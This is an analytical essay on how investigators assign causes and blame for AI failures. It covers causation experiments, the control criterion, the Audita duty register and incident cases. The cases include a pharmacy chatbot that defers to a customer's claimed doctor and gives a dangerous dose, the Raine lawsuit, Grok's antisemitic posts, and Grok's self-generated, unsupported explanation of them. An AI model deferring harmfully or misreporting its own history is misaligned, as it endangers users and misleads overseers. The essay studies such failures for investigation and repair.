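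Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people do imagine alternatives in this way. Their participants read about a Mr Jones, who died on his way home when a teenager on drugs ran a red light and hit him. In one version of the story, Jones had left work early, and people tended to think "if only" he had left at his regular time. In another, he had taken an unusual route, and they tended to wish he had taken the usual one.

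### Do people mean that someone is to blame?

Two other explanations fit the pen experiment. The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that when people react badly to someone's conduct, they want to blame that person, so they exaggerate the person's causal role to justify the blame. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann proposed in 2016 that the word "cause" is ambiguous. It can mean that something contributed to an outcome or that somebody is morally accountable for it. In their view, when a person has broken a moral rule, participants take the question to be about accountability, so they aren't misjudging the person's causal role.

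Hitchcock and Knobe tried to separate these explanations from their own with stories in which somebody or something breaks a norm but nobody is to blame. Their study had 3,422 participants. In one story, an intern who wants to give a patient a new drug needs signatures from a pharmacist and a doctor. The pharmacist signs properly. The doctor signs against hospital policy, which forbids the drug for this condition because it may have dangerous side effects. The patient recovers. On average, participants rated the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery 3.9, and the same statement about the pharmacist's decision 2.5. The result is less decisive than it looks because, although nobody can blame the doctor for a recovery, participants may still have disapproved of the doctor's recklessness, and a person can be accountable for a good outcome.

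Their other story avoids both problems because it has no people in it. A machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red one isn't, but one day both do. On average, participants rated the statement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit 4.9, and the statement about the black wire's 2.7. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or held doctorates in philosophy showed the same preference, which makes it less likely that people were confusing causation with blame.

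Samland and Waldmann asked people about a story in which Tom employs two gardeners, Alex and Benni, and wants both to use only one fertiliser because a combination could damage his plants. Alex uses the right one, Benni uses another, and the plants that both of them tend dry up. Benni's breach affected people's judgments about which gardener caused the damage, but not about which chemical did. What Benni knew also mattered, such as whether Tom had told him about the rule. Both results make sense if people interpret the question about gardeners, but not the one about chemicals, as a question about accountability.

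Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, repeated the experiment and analysed answers from 439 people. They also asked whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener could have done differently, or how things could have gone differently with each chemical, and the answers followed the same pattern as the causal judgments. People apparently imagined Benni acting differently without imagining a different chemical, so the garden results also fit Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation.

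A second experiment by Phillips and Kominsky better distinguishes the theories. A vending machine in a university department has several levers, including a red one and a black one. Professor Smith pulls the red lever, an assistant pulls the black one, and a student who later needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, both levers dispense pencils, but professors aren't allowed to take any. In another, professors may take pencils, but the red lever is supposed to dispense only erasers and frequently produces a broken pencil too. Professor Smith is new, doesn't know about the fault, and only wants an eraser.

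When the professor broke the rule, participants tended to choose the professor over the assistant, but had no similar preference for the red lever over the black one. When the lever malfunctioned, they tended to choose the red lever over the black one, but not the professor over the assistant. Participants didn't think the malfunction was unlikely, so its rarity can't explain the result. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, likewise concluded that malfunctions affect judgments about objects much as immoral acts affect judgments about people.

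The accountability explanation does not predict this, since nobody holds a lever accountable. A defender could reply that people tend to see objects, and even nature, as agents. These participants may have seen the lever that way, but the reply needs evidence that they did.

Blame may still play some part. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, asked 1,283 people about Alice and Zoe, who both log in to their company's computer. Neither knows that the computer does something automatically when two people are logged in. In some versions, Zoe breaks a policy that allows only Alice to log in that morning. The policy keeps someone free to answer the phone and has nothing to do with what the computer does. People were still more inclined to name Zoe as the cause when she broke the policy. But their answers also depended on whether the computer deleted important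 emails, deleted viruses or sent an empty message, none of which either woman could have foreseen. The value of the outcome should have made no difference if only the breach of a norm mattered.

Investigators should be wary of this tendency to count irrelevant breaches. If the pharmacy had also forgotten to renew an unrelated licence, people might be more willing to name it as the cause, although renewing the licence would not have kept the schedule from the customer. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference between breaking a rule and causing a failure with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying a passenger plane. The plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff had failed to replace a component. The pilot and the staff all broke rules, but the pilot's breach did not cause the dive.

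### Can a model malfunction?

The experiments with the wire and the lever suggest that a model's output can breach a norm even if the model isn't an agent. An investigator can say that the pharmacy's chatbot gave a dose it was never supposed to give, without deciding whether it did so deliberately. A malfunction also doesn't have to be rare. The vending machine's lever failed often, and a model that gave dangerous doses in 90% of runs would be malfunctioning as much as one that did so in 2%.

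The story about the wires states where each wire belongs, but it is harder to decide how a language model is supposed to work. A model has a training process and often a written specification, and the two can conflict. A model that defers to customers may be behaving as its training shaped it while breaking a specification that tells it not to. The intended use also matters. Bad dosing advice from a model sold for health services is a malfunction, but if the developer sold the model only for writing advertisements, the more obvious departure from the norm is the pharmacy's decision to use it for medicine. Participants in these experiments were told the norm, so their answers don't show what people do when the norm is in dispute.

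### When common behaviour breaks a rule

Suppose nine in ten comparable models defer to a reported doctor's approval, but this developer's published specification forbids it. Suppose also that nine in ten pharmacies run a dose check, though no rule requires one. The missing check is abnormal by frequency, but the model's tendency to defer is not. The score for rare conditions, counted by day of service as before, is about 0.96 for the missing check and about 0.16 for training. Training is abnormal by the specification because it produced a model that breaks the developer's rule, whereas the pharmacy has broken no rule.

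Hitchcock and Knobe's overall sense of normality doesn't settle this case, since they don't weight the different kinds of norm. The version of the pen story in which only professors habitually took pens suggests that people would follow the rule and name the training. Frequency is also ambiguous. Sytsma et al. (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, distinguish what is typical of one agent from what is typical of a population. Deferring may be typical of this model even if hardly any other model does it, so an investigator who calls it "normal" needs to say which they mean.

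Rules can conflict with each other too. Each of the following could apply to the pharmacy, although their contents are invented:

| Source of the rule | What it might require | Condition that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's model specification | The model never exceeds the maximum dose on a customer's word | Weights |
| Developer's usage policy | Businesses that give medical advice keep dose filters on | Missing check |
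| Pharmacy's instructions to the model | The model refers dosing questions to a pharmacist | Weights |
| Pharmacy's terms for customers | Customers do not ask the chatbot for medical advice | Message |
| Industry practice | Pharmacy chatbots run a dose check | Missing check |
| Law | Companies take reasonable care to avoid injuring customers | Weights, missing check or both |

The random draw breaks none of these rules. It could be part of a breach only if someone had set a limit on how often the model may fail, such as one dangerous answer in a thousand runs of the same message.

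### Rules written by a party to the dispute

The developer and the pharmacy wrote four of the six rules in the table. The pharmacy's terms are especially convenient for the pharmacy because, if customers may not ask for medical advice, every harmful answer about a dose begins with a customer breaking a rule.

Hitchcock and Knobe's defence of ordinary causal judgments helps to show what is wrong with such a rule. They argue that when people pick a norm violation as the cause, they usually pick something sensible to change. In one of their examples, Lauren is supposed to oil a factory's machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could have oiled it, but the factory runs on the assumption that she is doing something else, so giving her the job might create new problems. Participants in an earlier experiment by Knobe agreed more strongly that Lauren caused the breakdown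 (3.34 on a scale from zero to six) than that Jane did (0.37).

That defence works for rules that a service depends on, but not for a term that forbids medical questions on a chatbot that the pharmacy advertises as a source of medical advice. Nobody designed the service expecting customers to obey the term, and the chatbot would have no purpose if they did. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that, for moral norms, it is better to correct bad conduct than to interfere with good conduct. That argument doesn't help the pharmacy either, because an honest customer who asks about a dose has done nothing wrong.

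People may also disagree about which conduct is wrong. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which "pro-life" and "pro-choice" participants made different causal judgments about acts intended to cause the death of a fetus. Some people also have more say than others over which norms prevail. Kronfeldner (2014), in *How norms make causes*, argues that the causes people notice depend on what "those in majority or power" are willing to change. Her example, which draws on work by two historians, is cancer. For decades after the Second World War, governments set limits on radiation and chemical emissions, and people usually named industry as the cause of cancer. In the 1980s scientists found more evidence that people's cells differ in how well they repair damage, while removing the hazards proved difficult and expensive. Policy began to expect individuals to adapt, and public advice shifted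 towards eating well and looking after oneself. People increasingly named the patient's own behaviour as the cause, even though industry was still producing carcinogens.

The question of who wrote the rule also arises in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August under negligence and product liability law, attributing his death to deliberate design choices. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product. It pointed to its terms of use, which forbid people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid all users to use it for self-harm or bypass its safeguards. The complaint and the answer each give one side's position, so neither establishes what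 caused the death.

Each side accuses the other of breaking a rule, but OpenAI wrote the rule it relies on. The terms can still matter, since a company can have good reasons to restrict who uses its product and how. The but-for test can't show how much weight they deserve, because any term that forbids the use in question will pass it. ChatGPT could not have contributed to Adam's death if he had never used it. More informative questions are whether the company enforced the term, whether it expected people to break it, and whether the user knew about it. The garden experiment suggests that ordinary people take a person's knowledge of the rule into account.

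Whoever writes a rule can also change it. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had, in the year before Adam died, loosened its rules for how ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide. If that is true, an investigator who compared the model's answers only with the rules in force at the time might find no breach, and would miss the decision to loosen the rules.

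### Assigning duties before anything goes wrong

Setting the rules before any harm occurs is one way to reduce these disputes. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) cites the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's view that accountability needs "standard or measurable expectations", because otherwise nobody can judge whether conduct was acceptable. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) puts this into practice for groups of AI agents and robots. Its system relies on a register of duties for each participant, whether a model, a robot controller or a human supervisor. Participants sign every message they send, and the system stores the messages in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

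After an accident, Audita answers four questions about each participant, which Du and Chen took from the law of negligence: which duties the participant had, whether the participant broke any of them, whether the participant's conduct made a difference, and what harm occurred. It tests whether the conduct made a difference by changing it and rerunning the events. It finds a participant culpable only if the participant both broke a duty and was causally involved, so it can report that the pilot in *Flight* broke a rule but did not cause the dive.

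A failure to act enters the analysis only if a registered duty required the action. This rule excludes the many irrelevant omissions that the houseplant example raised. For example, the phone maker's failure to filter doses on the customer's phone is excluded unless the maker had a registered duty to filter them.

Suppose the register gives the pharmacy's developer a duty to keep the model from exceeding maximum doses, and gives the pharmacy a duty to run the check. Both companies broke their duties and both breaches made a difference, so Audita would find both culpable. The customer would be causally involved but not culpable. If the register contained no duty to run the check, only the developer would be culpable, even though the events were the same. In Du and Chen's tests, changing the standard for duties while holding the causal facts fixed reversed the finding on culpability in 69.8%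 of cases. They conclude that a verdict must always be stated together with the standard used to reach it.

Du and Chen also tested Audita on failures by teams of language models solving maths problems. Its error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. When they removed the duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408. These figures show that Audita applies its standard consistently, but not that the standard is right, because the answers Du and Chen counted as correct also depended on the duties. Their results on 300 simulated accidents with no culprit are more telling. Audita never blamed anyone, while the language models named somebody every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

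A computer must be able to check Audita's duties from what a participant wrote and the information it acted on, without knowing the right answer. Du and Chen prove that if participants can follow every duty and still make honest mistakes, no such set of duties can both clear everyone who complied and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. If the pharmacy's developer had registered only a duty to answer politely and on topic, a polite, on-topic reply with a dangerous dose would have complied.

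Whoever drafts the register therefore has much the same advantage as whoever drafts the terms of use. Registering duties in advance does stop a company from inventing a rule after the harm. The developer and the pharmacy would also have to agree on their duties before either knew which of them would later want to avoid blame. Customers are unlikely to take part in that negotiation, so a regulator may have to insist on the duties that protect them.

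## Control and the "what we can fix" rule

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood proposed a way of choosing causes that doesn't require agreement about duties. In a 1938 paper, which he reworked for *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he discussed a car that fails to climb a hill. The hill and a loose high-tension cable in the car are both causally relevant, but drivers name the cable because they can reattach it but can't flatten the hill. As Kronfeldner explains, Collingwood agreed with them and described the cause in such cases as "the thing that I can put right".

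Collingwood distinguished three senses of the word "cause". One refers to giving people a motive to act, one belongs to theoretical science, and one belongs to practical fields such as medicine. In the practical sense, the cause of an event is something people can produce or prevent, thereby producing or preventing the event. The control criterion applies this sense to a choice among several conditions, so the cause is the condition that someone could have produced or prevented.

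In 1955 the philosopher Douglas Gasking compared causal statements to recipes. In his view, people say that A causes B when they could produce something like A as a way to produce something like B. *The Causation Recipe*, which defends this approach, adds that anyone who speaks this way assumes there is a general technique for producing A.

In the pharmacy case, the control criterion excludes the draw, because nobody chooses which token the software draws. The other three conditions remain, because somebody could have changed each of them. Collingwood accepted that people who can control different conditions will name different causes, and called this the relativity of causes.

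The control criterion is easy to confuse with Woodward's interventionism, a theory of what makes something a cause at all. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward defined an intervention on C, roughly, as a change to C that can affect E only through C. C is a cause of E if some possible intervention on C would change E. If the pharmacy replaced its model and restored its check on the same day, that would not be an intervention on the weights alone, because any improvement might come from the check.

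Something can be a cause even if no one is able to intervene on it. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although no one can move the moon, because the tides would change if something moved it. By this standard, the sampling draw is also a cause of the harm.

### Understanding, control and blame

Joel Feinberg's "Sua Culpa" (1970) distinguishes three reasons people single out a cause: to understand an event, to control events of that kind, and to blame someone. Each can lead to a different answer about the pharmacy. Engineers who already know how the service works may learn most from the draw, which explains why this customer saw the schedule when others who sent similar messages did not. Someone who wants to prevent another overdose will find it more useful to know about the missing check. Someone assigning blame needs to know who switched the check off and what that person knew at the time.

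Someone can control a condition without being at all to blame for it. If a routine software update had switched the check off without anyone noticing, nobody might be to blame, but restoring the check would work just as well. An incident report that names the condition that is easiest to repair can still read like an accusation against whoever controls it.

### The best place to intervene

Several conditions are usually within somebody's control, so the control criterion seldom identifies just one. In the modern version, people choose as the cause the condition that would be best to change. Woodward compares this optimal intervention account with the necessity-sufficiency score, which ranks conditions by how often they hold.

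The optimal intervention account and the score usually agree. If either of two diseases is enough to kill, doctors who want to prevent deaths should start with the more common one, and the score also ranks it higher. But the two differ on the malnourished patient who dies after catching an infection. Woodward would rather attribute her death to malnutrition, and the optimal intervention account supports him, since feeding her properly would have helped against every infection. The score ranks her particular infection higher because it is rarer than malnutrition. Woodward allows that this may be closer to what most people would say.

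The model's habit of deferring is like the malnutrition. Customers might trigger it by mentioning a doctor, a nurse or a hospital leaflet, so stopping one kind of message would leave the others. That is a reason to choose the weights as the cause rather than the message, no matter how common such models are.

In the experiment where blockers stopped both balls, participants chose each ball half the time. Neither account, as people usually interpret it, predicts this result. Woodward suggests that participants may have been thinking about how to make the same thing happen again. Blocking either ball would do that, so they would have had no reason to prefer one. But when either ball was enough and both got through, people preferred the one that usually got through, and the account explains this only if they were thinking about prevention. Without some way to predict which aim people will have,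 the account can fit either result.

Even a good fit wouldn't show that people are thinking about control. Woodward describes an alternative from the psychologist Patricia Cheng, who suggests that people may treat the question as a diagnosis. If either of two diseases would produce a patient's symptoms and a doctor knows nothing else, the doctor should suspect the more common one. People who reasoned this way would also favour common causes whenever one cause is enough to produce the effect.

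The optimal intervention account is usually based only on how often each condition holds. Woodward points out that how easily a condition can be produced or stopped ought to matter too. Lightning and lit matches are both rare, but lightning is hard to produce or stop, while a match is easy to light. He would like to see experiments on whether difficulty separately affects people's judgments. Difficulty should certainly affect any choice between restoring a check and retraining a model.

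### Where investigators stop

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator needs some reason to stop looking. Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic stop rule. Under this rule, the search ends at an event that is familiar, is abnormal enough to explain the accident, and has a known cure.

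The missing dose check meets all three requirements, so an investigator at the pharmacy would probably stop there. But suppose staff had switched it off because it kept blocking correct answers and customers complained. If the pharmacy restores the check and it still blocks correct answers, someone will probably switch it off again. The investigator would need to ask why the check was missing to discover this problem.

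Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, consider the choice of stop rule arbitrary and argue that the causes an investigation emphasises therefore depend heavily on the investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined these assumptions in eight investigation manuals for *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). They concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect its manual's accident model, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

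The same three researchers interviewed 22 Swedish investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). They found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which a practical remedy was available at the time. Most of the pressures behind these shortcuts were organisational and had little to do with faulty reasoning. A questionnaire study, *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, supports this finding, since its 108 Swedish investigators reported that investigation staff were rather scarce. Interviews and questionnaires can't show how often a longer search would have led to a better repair.

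Stopping the search for causes early makes sense for someone who has to prevent a repeat this week, but it can leave out information that matters when people compare reports. If 50 pharmacies each record only a missing check, nobody will learn that all 50 were using the same model.

### Four repairs for the pharmacy

The pharmacy could add a line to its system prompt, lower the temperature or restore the check, and the developer could retrain the model. Without any repair, the service would produce about one dangerous schedule a day at the request rates assumed earlier.

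| Repair | Dangerous schedules in 100 days | What else it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| New system-prompt line | 36 | Little, unless the line covers other errors |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 2 | Other rare errors at this pharmacy |
| Check restored | 0 | Any other dose above the maximum at this pharmacy |
| Model retrained | 10 | The same deference at other businesses |

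These figures are illustrative. The system prompt figure assumes the same proportional reduction that Ping and colleagues measured when they supplied the verified medical answer, and a general warning about doctors might have a smaller effect. The temperature figure comes from the earlier single-token example. The retraining figure simply assumes that retraining removes nine-tenths of the problem, and the figure for the check assumes that it catches every excessive dose.

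Lowering the temperature also makes common mistakes more frequent, even though it suppresses rare ones, because it makes likely tokens likelier. If some other message led to a dangerous answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, the same calculation gives 69% at temperature 0.5. The pharmacy would need to know whether its model's mistakes tend to be rare or common before treating temperature as a safety setting.

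On these numbers, a check is the best repair for the pharmacy, so under the control criterion the lack of one is the cause. There are three main objections to inferring causes from repairs this way.

### Causes that nobody can control

People say that an earthquake destroyed a town, although nobody could have stopped the earthquake. Kronfeldner notes that people also sometimes ignore conditions they could control. Someone could keep oxygen out of a barn, but people don't name oxygen as the cause when the barn burns down.

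Her solution is to replace the ability to control something with the willingness to control it. People single out what they want to change, or hope to change one day, and leave what they want to keep in the background. For much of the twentieth century, geneticists explained traits by genes they could not alter. They could easily control a plant's water supply, but they held it constant while they studied the genes.

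The pharmacy could have closed the chatbot at any time, but its report probably won't name the failure to do so as a cause, because the pharmacy wasn't willing to close it. This shows a danger in the control criterion, since a pharmacy unwilling to pay for the check could also treat the missing check as a background condition. Kronfeldner adds that choices of this kind change what is normal. If every pharmacy restores its check after this incident, the next missing check will be more unusual, and investigators will be quicker to name it as the cause.

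The earthquake is harder for her account, because she considers it unreasonable to be willing to control something when there is no hope of ever doing so. Feinberg's distinction gives a simpler reply. People name the earthquake to explain the damage, and the control criterion was never meant for that. Similarly, the sampling draw explains why this run went wrong, although nobody could have chosen it. The most anyone can do is change the odds of a safe draw, for example by lowering the temperature.

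### Aspirin and headaches

An aspirin can cure a headache, but it would be odd to say that a lack of aspirin caused it. A remedy doesn't have to reverse the cause of a problem, so knowing what would fix a failure may reveal little about what caused it.

A new system-prompt line might prevent the failure, but that doesn't make its absence the cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. If the line would have changed the model's answer, its absence passes the but-for test, but so does the absence of many other lines that nobody thought of writing. Changing the temperature is much the same, provided that 1 was an ordinary setting. Restoring the check is different because it reverses something the pharmacy did. Retraining would also remove one of the conditions that produced the harm, the model's habit of deferring.

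Defenders of the control criterion can answer by applying it only to conditions that an investigator has already identified as part of what happened. The check and the weights would qualify, and the unwritten line would count as a remedy. An incident report can record the cause and the remedy separately, and the two need not match. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel describe fixing what you find as an ideal in accident investigation, but a mismatch isn't always a failure, because the best available remedy sometimes doesn't address the cause.

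### When a patch leaves the disposition in place

Restoring the check does not make the model less deferential. The next customer might say that a doctor has approved combining two medicines, both of which contain acetaminophen. If the check tests each medicine separately, it will find neither dose above the maximum and let the answer through. The new line might help here if it mentions combinations. Lowering the temperature helps only if agreeing with the customer is the less likely answer. Retraining is the only one of the four repairs aimed at the model's deference, though it could fail, or reduce deference about doses but not about combinations.

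This objection depends on how broadly the investigator describes the harm. The check is the best place to intervene if the aim is to prevent doses above the maximum. If the aim is to prevent dangerous medical advice, the check covers only part of the problem and the weights become a stronger candidate. An investigator can avoid much of the difficulty by first deciding which failures a repair has to prevent, and then comparing repairs. The pharmacy can also restore the check today while it asks the developer for a better model.

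### Anthropic's repairs of September 2025

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and blame training for strange answers that have another cause. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic traced weeks of poor answers from Claude to three faults, none of them in the weights. First, the company's software had sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Second, a misconfiguration on other servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English question. Third, a fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the software return the wrong tokens when it searched for the most probable ones.

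Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the changes that had caused trouble instead of retraining the model. Retraining would have been slow, and the new model would have run on the same faulty servers. For the compiler fault, Anthropic replaced the fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. This avoided the faulty operation but did not fix the compiler itself, and Anthropic was working on that separately with the compiler's engineers.

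The history of the third fault also supports the worry about patches. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which turned out to have been hiding the compiler fault as well. For eight months the patch had worked well enough that nobody had a reason to look further.

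### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Engineers often want to reproduce a failure before they repair it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues argue in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) that reproducing a failure requires a different kind of explanation from preventing it. They studied simulated self-driving cars that crash on tracks with obstacles. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when every other obstacle is gone. A *necessary explanation* is a set whose removal from the original track prevents that crash. Neither set includes an unnecessary obstacle.

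In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone would not reproduce it. Someone who had found only the first set might remove obstacle 3 and wrongly believe they had solved the problem.

The pharmacy case shows the same contrast more simply, since reproducing the failure requires all four conditions, while removing any one prevents it. A tester who has the right model, sends the customer's message and leaves the check off still depends on the sampling draw, and would need about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the schedule. If the customer had claimed that both a doctor and a pharmacist approved the dose, and either claim was enough, a tester could reproduce the failure with one claim but would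 have to remove both to prevent it by changing the message.

Finding the sets takes many simulations. Yaacov and colleagues used two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles on each track, to test a method that first estimates which obstacles matter most. It found a necessary explanation in fewer runs than an exhaustive search in every setting they tried, though the saving was sometimes small. They also used these explanations to find similar tracks on which the car did not crash. In almost every setting, these tracks were closer to the original than those from two other methods.

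The method treats the neural network that drives the car as a fixed black box and assumes that nothing else in the simulation varies by chance. It also holds fixed the obstacle that the car hit, partly to represent things that nobody can repair. Only the remaining obstacles can appear in a necessary explanation, so the method can't identify a badly trained network as the problem, even if the same car crashes on most tracks. An investigator who applied the method to the pharmacy and allowed only prompts and filters to vary would never find that the model needed retraining.

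## Why developers, deployers and users name different causes

Collingwood used a car accident to illustrate the relativity of causes, the idea that each person names as the cause the condition they can change. A car skids on a corner, hits the kerb and overturns. The driver names the cause as cornering too fast, and learns to drive more carefully. The county surveyor names a fault in the road's surface or slope, and learns that roads need to be more skid-proof. The manufacturer names the car's design, and learns to lower the centre of gravity.

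Collingwood held that "the cause was the speed" is short for "the cause, for the driver, was the speed". He accepted the odd consequence that an event has no cause, in this practical sense, for someone who can't change any of its conditions.

### When the answers conflict

The driver, the surveyor and the manufacturer can all be right, and they agree about what the accident depended on. The driver and the surveyor, for example, can both accept that the car would have got round the corner on a better road or at a lower speed.

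Some disagreements are about the facts. If the driver says that the car would have overturned at half the speed, he denies that his speed was necessary for the accident, and a test on the same corner could prove him wrong. Others remain even when everyone accepts the facts. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, Dray imagines two historians arguing over whether Hitler's invasion of Poland or Chamberlain's pledge to defend it caused the Second World War. Both can accept that the invasion and the pledge were necessary, and that each man could have acted differently. Dray thinks they are arguing about who was to blame.

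People can also disagree about who should act next. In the pharmacy case, any one repair would have prevented the harm. Once the pharmacy has restored its dose check, the developer has less reason to retrain the model, and if the developer promises to retrain it, the pharmacy has less reason to restore the check. Each company can accept that all four conditions were necessary and still want the other to make the repair.

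Dray also loosened Collingwood's principle. A chemist, a night-watchman and an investigator from City Hall may name different causes of one explosion, depending on how each hopes to avoid another. A historian who could never have prevented the explosion can still adopt any of their points of view. This change is sensible because otherwise a journalist or a court could not name the cause of a chatbot's failure, but it also lets speakers choose whose powers to talk about.

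### What each party can change

Many deployers reach a model only through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and receive answers. They can't inspect or retrain the model's weights. The costs in the table are rough assumptions.

| Party | What it can change | Cost | Cause under the control criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights | Months of training and testing | The model's habit of deferring |
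| Pharmacy running an open-weight model | Dose check, system prompt, temperature, weights | A minute to restore the check, much more to retrain | The missing check |
| Pharmacy with API access only | Dose check, system prompt, choice of supplier | A minute to restore the check, weeks to change supplier | The missing check |
| Customer | The message, and whether to follow the answer | A phone call to a pharmacist | The message |

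API access makes little difference to which cause the pharmacy names, because the dose check runs in the pharmacy's own software after the model has replied. It would matter if the pharmacy had no such check to restore and the system prompt didn't help, because the pharmacy could then only change supplier or close the service.

The customer's row is harder to accept. If people must name what they could have changed, the injured customer has to name their own failure to send an honest message, because the message was the only one of the four conditions in their power. But the customer sees neither the weights nor the system prompt, and has no reason to suspect that mentioning a doctor affects the answer. They can't prevent the injury with a change they don't know would help. Under Dray's looser version, the customer can adopt the pharmacy's point of view and name the missing check.

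The parties also have different evidence. The developer can compare two versions of the weights on the same message. A pharmacy with API access can test its prompt and its check, but switching to another supplier's model changes all the weights at once, so the pharmacy won't learn which trained habit mattered. The customer can only reword the message and send it again, and if 2% of runs give a dangerous answer, a few harmless replies prove very little. So parties may name the conditions they control partly because those are the only ones they can test.

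### Repairing and blaming

When planning repairs, it helps to ask what you can change. The pharmacy restores its check, whether or not the developer behaved well, and the developer works on how readily the model defers. If both do this, customers get two protections, and each may catch dangerous advice that the other misses.

Each party can just as truthfully say what the others could have changed. The developer can say that the pharmacy could have left the check on. The pharmacy can say that the developer could have trained a less deferential model, and both can say that the customer could have phoned a pharmacist. Collingwood's principle permits all of these statements because it defines the cause for a given person, regardless of who is speaking. The developer can therefore truthfully say that, for the pharmacy, the cause was the missing check.

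It doesn't follow that the pharmacy is to blame. Dray points out that blame concerns what people should have done, not only what they could have done. The developer's full argument would be:

1. With the check on, the customer would not have seen the schedule.
2. The pharmacy could have left the check on.
3. The pharmacy ought to have left it on, and had no good excuse.
4. The developer had done everything that it ought to have done.

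The pharmacy can make the same argument against the other company by citing the weights instead of the check. Its claims about what would have prevented the harm and who could have done it will still be true. Those claims alone therefore give neither company a reason to blame the other rather than itself. A company also needs to show what each of them ought to have done, for example by citing a contract, a law or an accepted practice that it didn't invent for this dispute.

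*What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?* describes engineers in supervisory or maintenance roles as preferring to think about human error, and those who design or manage systems as preferring systemic causes. A supervisor who names a worker's slip may be planning better training or looking for someone to punish. Either aim can produce the same finding, so it helps to ask what the supervisor intends to do next.

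### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

Musk's explanation the next day was that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). He added that it was too eager to please and be manipulated, and that the company was dealing with this.

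xAI published a different account later that week. According to the long extracts in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added a set of outdated instructions to Grok, and they stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions as Anthropic later did with its coding tool. They identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. In a passage quoted by Wccftech, the company called the root cause "independent of the underlying language model".

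The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called this explanation "a flimsy excuse" and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. It noted that Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that xAI had disclosed little about the training data. Axios adds that Musk had suggested in June that he would retrain Grok.

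PolitiFact quotes a post in which Grok generated another explanation, attributing the earlier posts to "an earlier model iteration". This conflicts with xAI's account. A chatbot can generate such an explanation without access to any record that would show whether it is true.

Unlike the people in Collingwood's example, xAI controlled nearly everything that anyone named as a cause. It trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the chatbot, so it was both developer and deployer. Musk, as head of the company, could order changes to any of these. Users controlled only their own posts, and The Decoder's writers controlled none of the conditions. If xAI released the update without trying it on hostile threads, that was within its control too.

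So limits on what xAI could change can't explain why it named the instructions rather than the training. It may have done so because removing a few lines is much quicker than retraining a model. xAI also had good evidence that the instructions were necessary for the failure, since the trouble began within a day of the update and the ablations linked it to particular lines.

xAI's ablations are poor support for the claim that the failure was independent of the model. They changed only the instructions and held the weights fixed, so they can't show whether the weights contributed. xAI would also need to give the same three lines to other models and see whether they behaved the same way. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and another model could quite possibly have followed them by being blunt and chatty. xAI may have meant only that no change to the model had set off the failure, which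 is a more modest claim that fits the evidence better.

Musk's explanation is compatible with xAI's, because an instruction to reflect the tone of a post could make a model more compliant. But Musk gives users a larger role. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, and compliance with a user's request can't explain those. His word "manipulated" also suggests that users did something wrong, a claim that needs separate support. He named a fault that his company could repair and also pointed to other people who had exploited it.

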